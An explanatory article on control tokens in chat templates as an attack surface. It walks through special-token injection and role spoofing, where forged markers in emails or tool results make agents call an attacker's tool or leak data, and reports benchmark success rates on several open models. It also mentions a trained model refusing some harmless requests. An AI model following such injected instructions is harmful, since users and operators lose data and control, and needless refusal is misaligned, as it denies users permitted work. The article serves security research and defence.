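# In-band control tokens as an attack surface in language model systems

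## How a conversation reaches a language model as one sequence of tokens

A language model is a program that takes a sequence of tokens, mostly words and pieces of words, and predicts which token comes next. Chat assistants run on such models, and so do agents, which also call other programs to search the web, read a mailbox or edit files. Before the model produces any output, software joins the operator's instructions, the user's request, the model's earlier replies and any text those programs returned into one sequence. Markers show where each part starts and ends and whose it is. The markers are also tokens in the same sequence.

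Anyone who can get text in front of the model, for example by sending an email, can add text to the same sequence as the markers. If some of that text is mistaken for a marker, the model may treat an outsider's words as the user's, or the software around the model may stop in the wrong place. The markers are therefore part of the system's attack surface, meaning the parts of it that an outsider can reach.

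### From characters to numbers

A language model computes only with numbers, so a program called the tokenizer first converts the text. It cuts the text into tokens and looks up each token's number, its token ID, in a fixed vocabulary. *Tool Calling*, a documentation page from the French AI company Mistral, gives an example in which "Hello," becomes 432, "how" becomes 523 and "are" becomes 87. The model might then predict 75, which the tokenizer turns back into "you". The IDs are only labels, so 432 is no more related to 433 than to 87. The model replaces each ID with an input vector, a list of numbers adjusted during training, and all its further processing of the token starts from that vector.

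Most of the vocabulary consists of ordinary tokens, which make up normal text. A few entries are special tokens, which the model's developer reserves for control, such as marking the start of a message. Each special token has its own ID and input vector. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in the open-weight model Qwen3. During the training that turns Qwen3 into a chat model, the vector of its start-of-message marker appears at every genuine message boundary, so the model learns from examples what the marker means. Nothing in the arithmetic of a standard model forces it to treat that vector as a boundary.

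Some developers once formatted conversations without special tokens. According to Mistral's *Control Tokens*, the company's first format used ordinary bracketed words as markers. Each marker could take three tokens, and a user could break the format by typing one into a message. Mistral then added new token IDs that no typed text maps to, so that only the software can insert them. Some tokenizers in use still map typed text to control tokens.

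### One conversation, step by step

Suppose an operator runs an email assistant. The system message, which holds the operator's standing instructions, is "You manage this mailbox." A user types "Read me my latest email." The model calls a mail program, which returns an email from an outside sender that reads "Lunch on Friday at noon?"

The application stores the conversation as a list of records, each with a role and some content. In its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) names five roles: system, developer (a company building on OpenAI's models), user, assistant and tool. At this stage the role is a separate field, so no wording in the content can change it. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that the Spec avoids details such as internal token formats because those may change while the desired behaviour stays the same.

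A set of rules called the chat template turns the records into a single sequence, with a role marker at the start of each message and an end marker after it. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company behind a widely used library for running models, states, "The chat is still just a sequence of tokens." The table shows the sequence a simple template would produce from the email conversation, counting every word and punctuation mark as one token. The marker IDs are examples, since each model family has its own.

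| Positions | What stands there | Token IDs | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marker that opens a system message | 200022 | Template |
| 2–6 | The standing instruction | Five ordinary IDs | Operator |
| 7 | End marker | 200020 | Template |
| 8 | Marker that opens a user message | 200021 | Template |
| 9–14 | The request | Six ordinary IDs | User |
| 15 | End marker | 200020 | Template |
| 16 | Marker that opens an assistant message | 200019 | Template |
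| 17–20 | The call to the mail program | Four ordinary IDs | Model |
| 21 | End marker | 200020 | Model |
| 22 | Marker that opens a tool output | 200027 | Template |
| 23–28 | The text of the email | Six ordinary IDs | Stranger |
| 29 | End marker | 200020 | Template |
| 30 | Marker that opens an assistant message | 200019 | Template |

The model receives these thirty numbers and predicts the thirty-first. The marker at position 30 is there because a model only continues a sequence. Hugging Face warns that without this marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

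The end marker at position 21 is the only one the model produced. The serving software, which runs the model and passes on its output, stops generation when that token appears and then runs the tool call. An end marker therefore controls software as well as guiding the model. In the record format of OpenAI's Spec, the application always sets the role, while the model generates the content and the signal that its turn is over. The application invokes the model again after each tool result until the model generates that signal.

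Templates vary a good deal between models. Hugging Face compares two chat models built on the same base model, one of which encloses each user message between a pair of markers while the other labels every speaker, and notes that either would perform far worse with the wrong markers. Mistral has separate tokens to enclose the list of available tools, to announce a call, and to enclose the result. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that many other models open every message with the same special token, followed by an ordinary word such as "user" or "tool". The role name in those templates is plain text that anyone could type, and it counts as a role only because the special token comes before it.

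### Who controls which step

The stranger in the example chose only the characters of the email. Zhan and colleagues assume the same limit in their experiments, where the attacker controls the content of one tool result but not the system message, the user's task, the tool descriptions or the server configuration. The tokenizer runs on the server, so the operator decides which IDs the stranger's characters become. If the email contained the typed spelling of a marker, the tokenizer's settings would determine whether the model received a real marker or ordinary tokens that spell one. The request and the logs would show the same string either way.

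An outsider therefore cannot insert a special token directly, but can write text that the operator's software converts into one, or text that the model treats like a special token even though it is made of ordinary tokens.

### Control in the same channel as content

In-band control signals travel through the same channel as the content they govern, while out-of-band signals use a channel that the content's writers cannot write to. In *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2024) argues that mixing data with commands is the root of many computer vulnerabilities, and he traces the problem from callers who whistled control tones into their telephones to attacks on language models.

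Chat markers are in-band because they share a token sequence with the user's text. When the tokenizer works as Mistral intends, an outsider cannot produce these markers by typing. This protects the tokenization step, but the system still depends on the model to tell markers from text, which it has learned to do from examples.

Engineers have three general ways to keep content from being mistaken for control signals, all much older than language models. One is escaping, which alters any content that looks like a control signal. In JSON, a common data format, a quotation mark ends a piece of text, so a program writing JSON puts a backslash before every quotation mark that belongs to the content. The program reading it then treats that mark as content rather than as the end of the text. Another way is to state the length in advance. For example, the sender announces 500 bytes of content, and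 the receiver counts off 500 bytes without looking for an end marker. Web servers often send pages this way.

The remaining way is to use a separate channel. The telephone network adopted one in the 1980s, when a new standard moved control commands out of the channel that carried voices. Parameterised database queries work similarly, with the program sending the command and the user's input as separate items. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* explains that the database engine cannot interpret the input as an instruction, whatever it contains.

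Each of these needs a receiver that applies the rule every time. Tokenizers and templates can do so because they are conventional programs, but nothing guarantees that the model will. A request in an email still reaches the model as tokens that spell it out, even when the email is in valid JSON, and the model may act on it. OpenAI advises developers to put untrusted text (text whose author has no authority over the system) into blocks reserved for it where these are available, and otherwise into JSON, XML or YAML. Under the Spec, the model should then treat any instructions found there as information. The formatting makes the boundary easier to see, but whether the model follows those instructions anyway depends on its training. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" between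 instructions and data.

### Prompt injection and the ranking of speakers

Prompt injection exploits that missing boundary by placing instructions in untrusted text so that a model follows them. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives examples such as an apartment listing with hidden text that gets an assistant to recommend it regardless of what the user asked for, or an email that leads an agent to find the user's bank statements and send them to the attacker. OpenAI likens this to phishing and calls it social engineering. The NCSC describes it as something developers do when they combine their own instructions with untrusted content and then rely on the answer as if a robust boundary separated the two. The obvious fix on OpenAI's description is to make the model harder to fool, while on the NCSC's it is to design the system so that it does less damage when the model is fooled.

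Model developers have put much of their effort into the former, mainly through the instruction hierarchy. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* that models were vulnerable because they often gave a stranger's text the same priority as the operator's. They compared this to a computer that runs every program with full system privileges. To fix it, they trained models to rank system messages over user messages, and user messages over tool output.

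To teach the model to follow instructions that agree with those above them, the researchers split compound requests, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, across different levels and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. When instructions conflicted, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-level one. They treated every instruction in a web result as conflicting. GPT-3.5 Turbo's resistance to attempts to extract the system message improved by 63%. Its resistance to jailbreaks, which try to get past a model's safety training, rose by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The model also began to refuse some harmless requests.

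The ranking is still in use. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) lists it as system, developer, user, tool, and reports further training on a small model, GPT-5 Mini. The model's score on conflicts between system and user messages rose from 0.84 to 0.95, while its score on conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 0.86. These results are good for trained behaviour, but they fall well short of the protection a parameterised query gives a database. The 2025 Spec goes further than a ranking by giving tool output no authority by default. A higher-ranking message can give it some, as when a user asks a coding assistant to add a feature and expects it to follow the project's own instruction files. OpenAI updated the Spec in August 2026, but none of the changes named in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concerns the ranking.

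A model can rank speakers only as reliably as it can identify them, and it identifies them from the role markers. Even a genuine marker records where the application put a piece of text, which may differ from who wrote it. The OpenAI Spec defines the user role as input from end users and also as a catch-all for data that the model should see. In one of its examples, a user pastes in an article on productivity whose last line is an instruction to search the user's email and forward the results to a stranger. The whole article arrives under the user's marker. Under the Spec, the model should work out where the pasted text begins and check with the user before acting. Developers can cause the same problem by pasting outside text into the message that holds their instructions. Wallace and colleagues recommend putting the two in separate messages so that the model can tell them apart.

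Forged markers are worse, because they turn the ranking to the attacker's advantage. Edelman and colleagues use the term role spoofing for untrusted text disguised as the user's. Most earlier attacks tried to make the model abandon its ranking, whereas role spoofing relies on it. Because the model is trained to rank the user above the tool, it follows the attacker's text as if it came from the user. In principle, the model could avoid the mistake by looking back to the most recent special token and reading the role that follows it, which Edelman and colleagues note is a simple operation for a model of this kind. Training does not guarantee that a model will rely on this operation, because in ordinary conversations the style of a message usually identifies the speaker just as well.

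## How typed text turns into a control token

Special-token injection occurs when a tokenizer turns untrusted text into real special tokens. Each special token usually has a written name as well as an ID, and most tokenizers replace the name with the ID wherever it appears, even in the middle of an email from a stranger.

Markers have written names because a chat template produces text. The template writes these names around each message, and the tokenizer then uses a stored list of them to turn each name back into a single ID. Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) explain in *Nameless Tokenization* that common tokenizers check this list before splitting the rest of the string into ordinary tokens. A marker's name therefore never reaches the splitting step.

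### From an email to a message boundary

Suppose the email about Friday's lunch also contains the typed name of the marker that opens a user message. The mail program returns the email, and the application correctly stores it as a record with the role "tool".

The template then copies the email's characters into the string, between the markers for a tool output. The tokenizer searches the string for names on its list and replaces each one with its ID, whether the template wrote it or the stranger typed it. The stranger's characters become 200021, the same ID as position 8 in the earlier table, where the user's real message began. The model looks up the same input vector in both places, so the forged marker looks just like a genuine one.

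When the template joins everything together, the system loses the information it needs to distinguish legitimate markers from injected ones. The developers of llama.cpp, a program for running models, point out that a template's output is a plain string, which doesn't record that difference.

Yang and colleagues put the requirement in mathematical form. Let C be the set of special-token IDs that the template uses, and let E(t) be the set of IDs that the tokenizer produces from a text t. Outsiders cannot forge a marker if

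E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every text t that an outsider could choose,

which means that no outside text ever produces an ID in C. Standard software fails this test on the simplest possible text, the marker's own name. It fails because a single function converts both the template's text and the messages, although the template must be able to name markers and the messages must not. Keeping the names secret would not help with open-weight models, since their developers publish the tokenizer and the template along with the model.

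### One ID or six

The same characters can also reach the model as ordinary text. In Qwen3, the name of the start-of-message marker is twelve characters long. Zhan and colleagues show that the tokenizer can encode those characters either as one special token or as six ordinary tokens. The software developer Simon Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, prints the numbers for a similar case in Microsoft's Phi-3. As a special token, the marker that opens an assistant message is 32001. As ordinary text, it is 529, 29989, 465, 22137, 29989, 29958. (One number occurs twice because the name contains the same punctuation mark twice.)

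The special token and the ordinary tokens that spell it are different inputs to the model, since only the special token has the vector that marks real message boundaries. The difference disappears when software decodes the IDs by looking up the characters for each one and joining them. In Qwen3, both versions decode to the same twelve characters, so a log of the text cannot show which version the model received. Running the logged text through the tokenizer again may not recover the difference either. Zhan and colleagues found that when they tokenized the whole prompt as one string, the six ordinary tokens merged into the special token. An investigator who did this could wrongly conclude that the model had received a forged marker when it had received only harmless ordinary tokens.

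A reliable record has to include the token IDs, both for research and for investigating incidents. Zhan and colleagues compared some of their results on Qwen3 with earlier ones that Chang and colleagues got from a hosted service, but nobody outside that service could observe how it had tokenized the forged markers. Zhan and colleagues recommend that studies of forged templates report the IDs alongside the text.

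### How the fault became known

OpenAI described the problem in a 2023 note on Chat Markup Language, the format ChatGPT's models used for conversations. The note showed the same conversation in two forms. One was a list in which each marker was a separate item, labelled as a token, with the message text in between. The other was a single string, which OpenAI called the "unsafe raw string" format and said "inherently allows injections from user input containing special-token syntax". OpenAI compared the danger to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form, for instance, becomes part of a database command.

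The warning mattered most to people who built prompts from raw strings, because OpenAI's higher-level interface handled the format for developers who used it. OpenAI also thought the format offered a chance to "mitigate and eventually solve" injections, since it labeled the source of each piece of text. That depended on models respecting the labels, which they still do only imperfectly.

In *Little Bobby*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2023) describes a related fault he found that summer. If a user typed the name of GPT-4's end-of-text marker, the service ignored it. But when GPT-4 itself produced the marker in an answer about a tokenizer, the reply continued into an unrelated text about obesity. Carlini guessed that the software stopped only at the end-of-conversation marker, not at the end-of-document marker. He reported the fault to OpenAI, which was not worried that anyone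 would exploit it, and he did not consider it a real exploit either. The episode still shows that screening what users type does not catch markers the model itself produces.

Willison's 2024 note was a comment on a post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Karpathy ran a string containing the name of an end-of-text marker through the Llama 3 tokenizer with its default settings. The tokenizer made two changes that a developer might not expect: it added a start-of-text token, 128000, at the front, and it replaced the typed name with the real end-of-text token, 128001.

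Karpathy was concerned about both security and reliability, since a stray marker gives the model a sequence unlike those it saw in training, and its response is unpredictable. He wanted libraries to stop recognising special tokens in strings, so that only separate code could add them. He also guessed that around half of existing code had bugs of this kind, an impression based on how subtle and badly documented the behaviour was rather than on a count.

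Willison wrote that the post had cleared up something that had confused him for most of a year, and he agreed that many implementations got it wrong. Both writers thought developers could probably avoid the problem by using the library function that applies a chat template, though Willison wanted that confirmed. Two years later, Yang and colleagues found that the function failed to prevent the problem in nearly every model they tested.

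In *Improper Neutralization of Reserved Special Tokens in AI Instruction Streams*, stevechristeycoley (2025) posted a proposal to add the fault to the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of the kinds of mistakes that make software vulnerable. The proposal covers role markers, tool-call markers, and start- and end-of-sequence markers.

### What common software does by default

The default that Karpathy criticised is still in place in the most widely used library, Hugging Face's Transformers. In its current documentation, *Tokenizer*, the option to split special tokens into ordinary ones is "False" by default, so marker text in a message stays whole and becomes a special token. Operators can turn the option on, but it only splits markers that the model's configuration lists as special.

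Yang and colleagues measured how widespread this default is. They took the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub and excluded 120 that had no chat template and 24 whose tokenizers would not load without running extra code. For each of the remaining 256, they put marker names into a user message, either alone, inside a sentence or in other forms, and checked whether the tokenizer produced a special token. All 256 tokenizers did. When they repeated the test with the function that applies the chat template, which Karpathy and Willison had hoped would be safe, all but one (99.6%) still produced special tokens.

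The exact name is not always necessary either. Yang and colleagues generated 16,415 altered spellings by changing case, spacing and character encoding, and 27.3% of them still put a special token into the sequence.

These results describe tokenizers, and an application built on one can add its own protection, but serving software often leaves the tokenizer's default behavior unchanged. Zhan and colleagues tested six chat and tool markers on version 0.11.0 of vLLM, a popular program for serving models. All six reached the model as special tokens, both from ordinary user messages and from tool output. Tool output is the more worrying route for an agent, because the user may never see the text that a tool returns. A later security advisory, OSV's *vLLM*, reports that versions from 0.6.1 up to 0.20.0 also treated the typed names of image and video placeholders as control tokens, which could crash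 the server.

The llama.cpp server's `/tokenize` endpoint, which converts text to tokens, used to always recognise special tokens. The change *server : add parse_special option to /tokenize endpoint* let callers turn this off but left it on by default. The project's newer template engine can record which parts of the string came from a user, so that later steps can treat them differently, but the calling program has to switch this feature on.

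OpenAI's tokenizer library, tiktoken, has a more cautious default. Its main encoding function raises an error when it meets a marker's name, and the developer must decide how to handle it. This stops the injection, but it also obstructs people with innocent reasons for writing about markers. In *Disallowed special token found*, a thread on the forum of the software company Sourcegraph, a user called krzysztop was working on teaching files about language models, which the coding assistant rejected because they contained marker names. The reply explained that this was a deliberate guard against prompt injection.

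Outsiders usually have to guess how a hosted service handles a control token's name when a user types it. In 2024, Karpathy noticed that ChatGPT could not repeat the name of the end-of-text marker, but he could not tell whether the service had deleted the marker or the marker had confused the model.

The software around a model can make its control tokens typeable even if the model's developer tried to prevent it. Mistral designed its control tokens so that no typed text would map to them. Yet when Yang and colleagues ran one of the company's models, Ministral 3 8B, with standard tokenization, typed marker names became control tokens. This is probably because their software, like most, built the prompt from a text template, which can insert a marker only by writing its name.

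### How the fault differs from prompt injection

Prompt injection does not require a control token. An email that asks the assistant to forward the latest bank statement consists entirely of ordinary tokens, so even a tokenizer that works perfectly will pass the request to the model intact. Yang and colleagues therefore say that fixing the tokenizer does not solve prompt injection, and that a plain-language instruction works as well after the fix as before.

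Special-token injection doesn't require an instruction, and it can happen without an attacker, because marker names appear in tutorials, source code and the logs of AI systems. Yang and colleagues built 200 test questions around such material, including an invented log entry containing an earlier prompt and its markers. They asked five models to do simple tasks with the text, such as copying it or counting the markers. With standard tokenization, the models got 8.5% right on average. One reason is that a model could copy an end marker exactly only by producing the real control token, which ended its answer.

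An attacker can combine the two by using a forged marker for role spoofing. Removing the real special token takes away only part of what makes the spoofed text look genuine, and how much this weakens the attack varies from model to model.

The distinction also explains why comparisons with SQL injection can fit one fault and mislead about the other. The NCSC rejects the comparison for prompt injection because models enforce no boundary between instructions and data. OpenAI, Karpathy and Willison applied it to special tokens, where it fits well. There, a conventional program parses untrusted text as its own control syntax, and engineers can prevent this by converting that text to tokens separately, much as a parameterised query keeps user input out of a database command. For this reason, Yang and colleagues call this fault the one part of the prompt injection problem where a guarantee is possible.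 The guarantee covers the token IDs that reach the model, but the model may still treat six ordinary tokens that spell a marker as the marker itself.

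## What a forged role marker gains from being a special token

Keeping special tokens out of untrusted text helps only as much as those tokens were helping the attacker. Zhan and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Chang and colleagues that imitating a model's chat template raised the average success rate of injected instructions from 5.18% to 32.05% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of multi-step agent tasks. That increase could come from the imitated template's recognisable text, from any real special tokens it contains, or from both.

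In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan and colleagues encoded the same forged markers either as special tokens or as the ordinary tokens that spell them. Because the wording is the same in both cases, it cannot explain any drop in the attack's success rate with ordinary tokens.

### One text, two encodings

Most of the tests used InjecAgent, a benchmark that gives a model a user's task and a tool result containing an attacker's instruction. The instruction is either to take a directly harmful action or to steal data. Zhan and colleagues drew 400 cases of each type and ran them on four open-weight models from different families: Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS-36B. An attack succeeded if the model's next step was to call the attacker's tool.

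The researchers ran each case in both encodings. Before running any model, they checked that the two prompts decoded to identical bytes and that the ordinary-token version had no special-token IDs left in the tool result.

Splitting the markers also lengthens the prompt, by about 16 tokens on Qwen3 and 32 on Llama-3.1. Longer and oddly divided text might weaken an attack for reasons unrelated to the markers. Models tolerate unusual splitting of ordinary text fairly well, but they perform somewhat worse on it. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured this effect across 20 benchmarks and found that Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its usual performance, Llama-3.1-8B 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B 73.1%.

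Zhan and colleagues therefore added a control. They left the forged markers as special tokens and split ordinary words at the start of the tool result instead, until the prompt had exactly as many tokens as the version with split markers. Writing S for the attack success rate, they defined the gap as

gap = S(special IDs, matched length) − S(ordinary tokens).

For direct harm on Llama-3.1-8B, this gives 97.8% − 39.7%, or about 58 percentage points. Without the added tokens, the attack with special IDs succeeded in 98.2% of cases, so the extra length alone lowered the success rate by less than half a percentage point.

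The researchers ran every setting three to five times. Although they set the models to choose the most likely token at each step, between 0.8% and 23.7% of individual cases changed outcome across identical runs. They counted a gap as established only if it was statistically significant in every run.

### Results on four model families

The table gives average success rates in per cent and gaps in percentage points. The "No markers" column gives the rate for the same instruction without the template's markers. Some gaps differ by 0.1 from the difference between the listed rates because of rounding.

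| Model | Attack type | Special IDs, matched length | Ordinary tokens | No markers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct harm | 97.8 | 39.7 | 51.6 | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Data theft | 99.2 | 49.1 | 53.4 | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | Direct harm | 71.1 | 11.1 | 0.0 | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | Data theft | 92.7 | 27.2 | 8.0 | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Direct harm | 84.8 | 26.2 | 31.1 | 58.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Data theft | 78.6 | 39.3 | 57.8 | 39.3 |
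| Qwen3-8B | Direct harm | 83.4 | 75.3 | 20.4 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Data theft | 90.0 | 89.5 | 41.6 | 0.5 |

All the gaps except the last are established. On Llama-3.1 and Seed-OSS, a forged marker in ordinary tokens was worse for the attacker than no marker. GLM-4.5 followed none of the direct-harm instructions without markers, and 71% of them when the markers had special IDs. On these three models, most of the attacker's gain from the template came from the special tokens.

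Qwen3-8B is the exception. Role markers spelled in ordinary tokens raised direct-harm success from 20.4% to 75.3%, and making them special tokens added only 8 points. On the larger Qwen3-32B, special tokens added 18 points over ordinary ones for direct harm.

The control splits words roughly 25 tokens before the first marker, whereas the ordinary-token version breaks up the marker itself, so the control could miss the effect of disruption near the marker. Zhan and colleagues tested this by moving the extra tokens next to the markers. Splitting the text just before a marker hardly changed the gaps. Splitting it just after one reduced Llama-3.1's direct-harm gap to 44 points and changed the other models' gaps by less than five points. Disruption near the marker therefore explains some, but less than half, of Llama-3.1's result.

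The gaps also persisted on fresh samples of cases and when a different program ran the models. They varied more with the forged text. With two other forged texts, Llama-3.1's direct-harm gaps were 55 and 62 points, close to the original. Qwen3-8B's were about zero and 19 points, and with the text that produced no gap, the attack succeeded about 94% of the time in either encoding. Changing the role that the forged message claimed moved the gap by no more than 3 points on these two models, which suggests that the boundary mattered there rather than the role it announced. On GLM-4.5, the same change moved the direct-harm gap by 25 points.

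### An earlier study that found no effect

Deng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Qwen3-8B. They selected injections that worked with a forged template but failed as plain instructions, then measured the probability that the model would produce the token for the target tool call. Splitting the special tokens into single characters lowered this probability from 100.00% to 99.99%.

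Attention is the mechanism by which the model draws on earlier tokens. Its average weight on the attacker's text fell from 10.82 to 6.22, but the predicted call barely changed. Removing the brackets from the markers, however, lowered the probability to 0.05%. Deng and colleagues concluded that the attack depends on text that looks like tags, whether or not it contains special tokens.

Zhan and colleagues replied that the measure was already at its ceiling. When they split the markers into characters in their own cases, the attack's success rate on Qwen3-8B fell 54 points relative to a control of matching length. They then measured probabilities in the 209 cases where the forged template had worked and the plain instruction had failed. Splitting the markers lowered the probability of choosing the attacker's tool only from 99.998% to 99.860%, much as Deng and colleagues had found. On Llama-3.1,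 where the probability started a little further below the ceiling, it fell from 95.5% to 55.7%.

The probability can stay near 100% while the attack fails because of how Zhan and colleagues read it. They wrote the start of a tool call into the prompt and checked which tool the model would name next. A model that would have called no tool, if left to itself, still has to name one. (Deng and colleagues describe their own measure as the probability of the token that begins the call, so the reproduction is close but may not be exact.)

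This is good evidence against the claim that special tokens make no difference on Qwen3-8B. It doesn't show whether they made a difference to the injections Deng and colleagues used, because those were optimised texts that Zhan and colleagues did not test. One of Zhan and colleagues' own forgeries worked equally well on Qwen3-8B in both encodings, and an optimised one might do the same.

The dispute also shows that Qwen3-8B's gap of 8 points depends on how the marker is divided into tokens. That figure is for the tokenizer's usual division, and finer division makes the text much harder for this model to use. Llama-3.1's gap instead shrank with finer division, from 58 points for the usual division to about 37 for single characters.

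### Complete agent tasks

InjecAgent stops at the model's next tool call. AgentDojo runs whole tasks, and an attack succeeds only if the tools have run and the attacker's goal has been reached. On 409 pairs of user tasks and injected tasks, Zhan and colleagues found a gap of 10.3 points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 points on Qwen3-32B. On the smaller model, the gap ranged from 2 points in banking tasks to 27 in travel tasks.

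The gaps are smaller partly because these attacks rarely succeed in any form. In a separate set of banking tasks, the attack on Llama-3.1 succeeded in 19.1% of cases with special IDs at matched length and in 6.7% with ordinary tokens. Using ordinary tokens lowered the success rate by only 12 points, but that was about two thirds of the attacker's successes, a slightly larger share than in the direct-harm cases on InjecAgent with the same model. Across four models and three kinds of task, the gap was positive in all ten combinations tested. In six of them, it was significant in every run.

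### When the prompt has a defence of its own

Yang and colleagues made a similar comparison on five open-weight models. Only one of these, Llama-3.1-8B, was also in Zhan and colleagues' main experiment. Here the untrusted text was in the user message. The tasks were simple, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, and the injected instruction was to output a particular string.

When the system message only described the job, forged user messages succeeded on average 99.9% of the time with special tokens and 92.8% with ordinary ones. This 7.1-point difference is close to the largest possible, because the ordinary version already succeeded so often. Nearly all of the difference came from one model, Ministral-3-8B. With a differently worded instruction, the average difference disappeared.

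Yang and colleagues then added a defence to the system message, telling the model to treat the user message as data. The plain instruction now succeeded only 4.1% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B and never on Ministral-3-8B. A forged user message with special tokens still succeeded 98.3% and 99.0% of the time, respectively, compared with 50.0% and 23.3% for one with ordinary tokens. With this defence, special tokens therefore added about 48 and 76 percentage points. Yang and colleagues did not match prompt lengths, but a few extra tokens are unlikely to explain differences this large.

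For the other models, the defence stopped nearly every attack on Gemma-4-31B in either encoding, and almost none on GPT-OSS-20B. On Qwen-3.8-27B, the encoding made little difference to how often forged user messages succeeded, but forged tool results succeeded 53.4% of the time with special tokens and 0.7% without them.

Special tokens can even make an attack less likely to succeed. Without the added defence, forged system messages succeeded 46.9% of the time with special tokens and 68.0% with ordinary ones. In ordinary tokens, the forged message stays inside the user message that the model is answering, and three of the five models were more likely to follow it there. Attackers also don't always need special tokens, since Edelman and colleagues found that forgeries without them still work on current models, including closed ones.

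### The vector at the marker's position

To test whether a forged marker gets its authority from its input vector, Zhan and colleagues kept the prompt with special tokens and replaced only the vectors at the markers' positions, so the prompt's length did not change. They ran all 510 direct-harm cases in the benchmark on two models. The success rates below are in per cent.

| What the model receives at the forged marker | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
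|---|---|---|
| The marker's own vector | 84.1 | 98.2 |
| The vector of another special token | 86.9 | 96.1 |
| The vector of the nearest ordinary token | 78.2 | 98.4 |
| The average vector of the ordinary tokens that spell the marker | 76.9 | 58.4 |
| The ordinary tokens themselves | 78.2 | 39.8 |

On Llama-3.1, replacing the marker's vector with the average of the vectors for the ordinary tokens that spell it lowered the attack's success rate by 40 percentage points. Nothing else in the prompt changed, so the marker's authority must depend on its vector. Using the vector of the nearest ordinary token instead left the attack just as successful, so the authority does not depend on the marker's particular ID. Users and attackers can't swap vectors inside a model, but the result suggests that ordinary tokens could get past tokenizer defences. In later tests, attackers who adapted recovered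 most of their success with ordinary tokens.

Qwen3-8B is a weaker test case, because splitting its markers in the usual way lowers the attack's success only slightly. Replacing the marker's vector with either of the ordinary alternatives lowered success by 6 or 7 points, about as much as splitting the marker did.

Zhan and colleagues also tested whether ordinary tokens could replace the special token if their average vector came close enough to its vector. The text of Qwen3's start-of-message marker can be split into ordinary tokens in 90 ways. For each marker, they compared the split whose average vector was closest to the special token's with the split whose average was farthest. Moving from the farthest to the closest added 12 points on Qwen3-8B, 17 on Qwen3-32B and none on Llama-3.1. Restoring the special token added a further 43, 18 and 47 points, respectively. A roughly similar average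 therefore helps on some models, but it does not replace the single vector.

### Instruction tuning and reasoning

Developers first train a base model to continue text of all kinds, then tune it to follow instructions in conversations. If special markers get their authority from this tuning, they should have less of it in base models. Zhan and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Seed-OSS-36B on 200 cases.

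Base models do not end their turns properly, so the researchers could not score their answers as tool calls. They supplied the start of a call and compared the model's raw scores, or logits, for the two tools it might name:

D = logit(attacker's tool) − logit(user's tool).

The gap is D with special IDs at matched length, minus D with ordinary tokens. Since e^D gives the odds of the attacker's tool against the user's, e^gap is the factor by which the special tokens multiply those odds. Tuned Qwen3-8B had a gap of 0.68, and e^0.68 is about 2, so the special tokens roughly doubled the odds.

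The base version of Qwen3-8B had a gap of −0.46, so it favoured the attacker's tool slightly more when the markers were ordinary tokens. Tuning raised the gap from 0.15 to 7.82 on Qwen3-1.7B and from −2.60 to 0.33 on Seed-OSS-36B. In all three pairs, the tuned model gave special markers more weight than its base did. This is consistent with a remark in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), a study of the internal features of language models, that the base version of Qwen3-1.7B cannot parse chat-template tokens.

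Zheng and colleagues found that base models produce garbled output when they receive unusually divided text, and that the ability to handle it appears during instruction tuning. This change, too, could have confounded the comparison, but the matched-length control guards against that because both prompts contain the same number of extra tokens. The effect of those extra tokens also did not differ significantly between base and tuned models.

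Reasoning also affected the gap. Qwen3-8B normally writes out its reasoning before it acts, and when Zhan and colleagues switched this off, its direct-harm gap grew from 8 points to 50. Attacks with special tokens succeeded slightly more often, while attacks with ordinary tokens fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, largely because the share of the model's answers with no tool call rose from 25% to 64%. A 26-point gap also appeared for data theft, where there had been no real gap before.

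Qwen3-32B showed the same pattern more weakly, with its gap growing from about 18 points to 35. On GLM-4.5, forgeries without special tokens already rarely succeeded. Switching off reasoning removed most of their remaining success, but this changed the gap by only 2 to 4 points. Reasoning evidently helped the attacker on these models, because when the tokens did not mark a boundary, the model could still infer one from the text and act on it.

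### Why training might produce this

Zhan and colleagues suggest that a special marker's vector can become a signal that a new message containing instructions has begun, because these markers appear only at real message boundaries in a model's chat training. On this account, a forged marker with the same vector triggers the same response, and the model follows the instruction without further reasoning. Ordinary tokens do not carry the signal, so the model must infer the boundary from what the text looks like.

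The experiments support parts of this explanation. The vector swaps show that the input vector matters, and the comparison of base and tuned models shows that tuning increases the marker's influence. It remains a conjecture that the placement of markers in the training conversations is the cause. Zhan and colleagues did not test this directly, which would require training otherwise identical models on conversations with the markers in different places.

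The size of the effect is also unexplained. In actual attacks, the direct-harm gap was 59 points for Seed-OSS-36B and 8 for Qwen3-8B, yet Seed-OSS-36B's gap in logits was only half as large as Qwen3-8B's, possibly because the researchers began every tool call in Qwen3's format, which Seed-OSS does not use.

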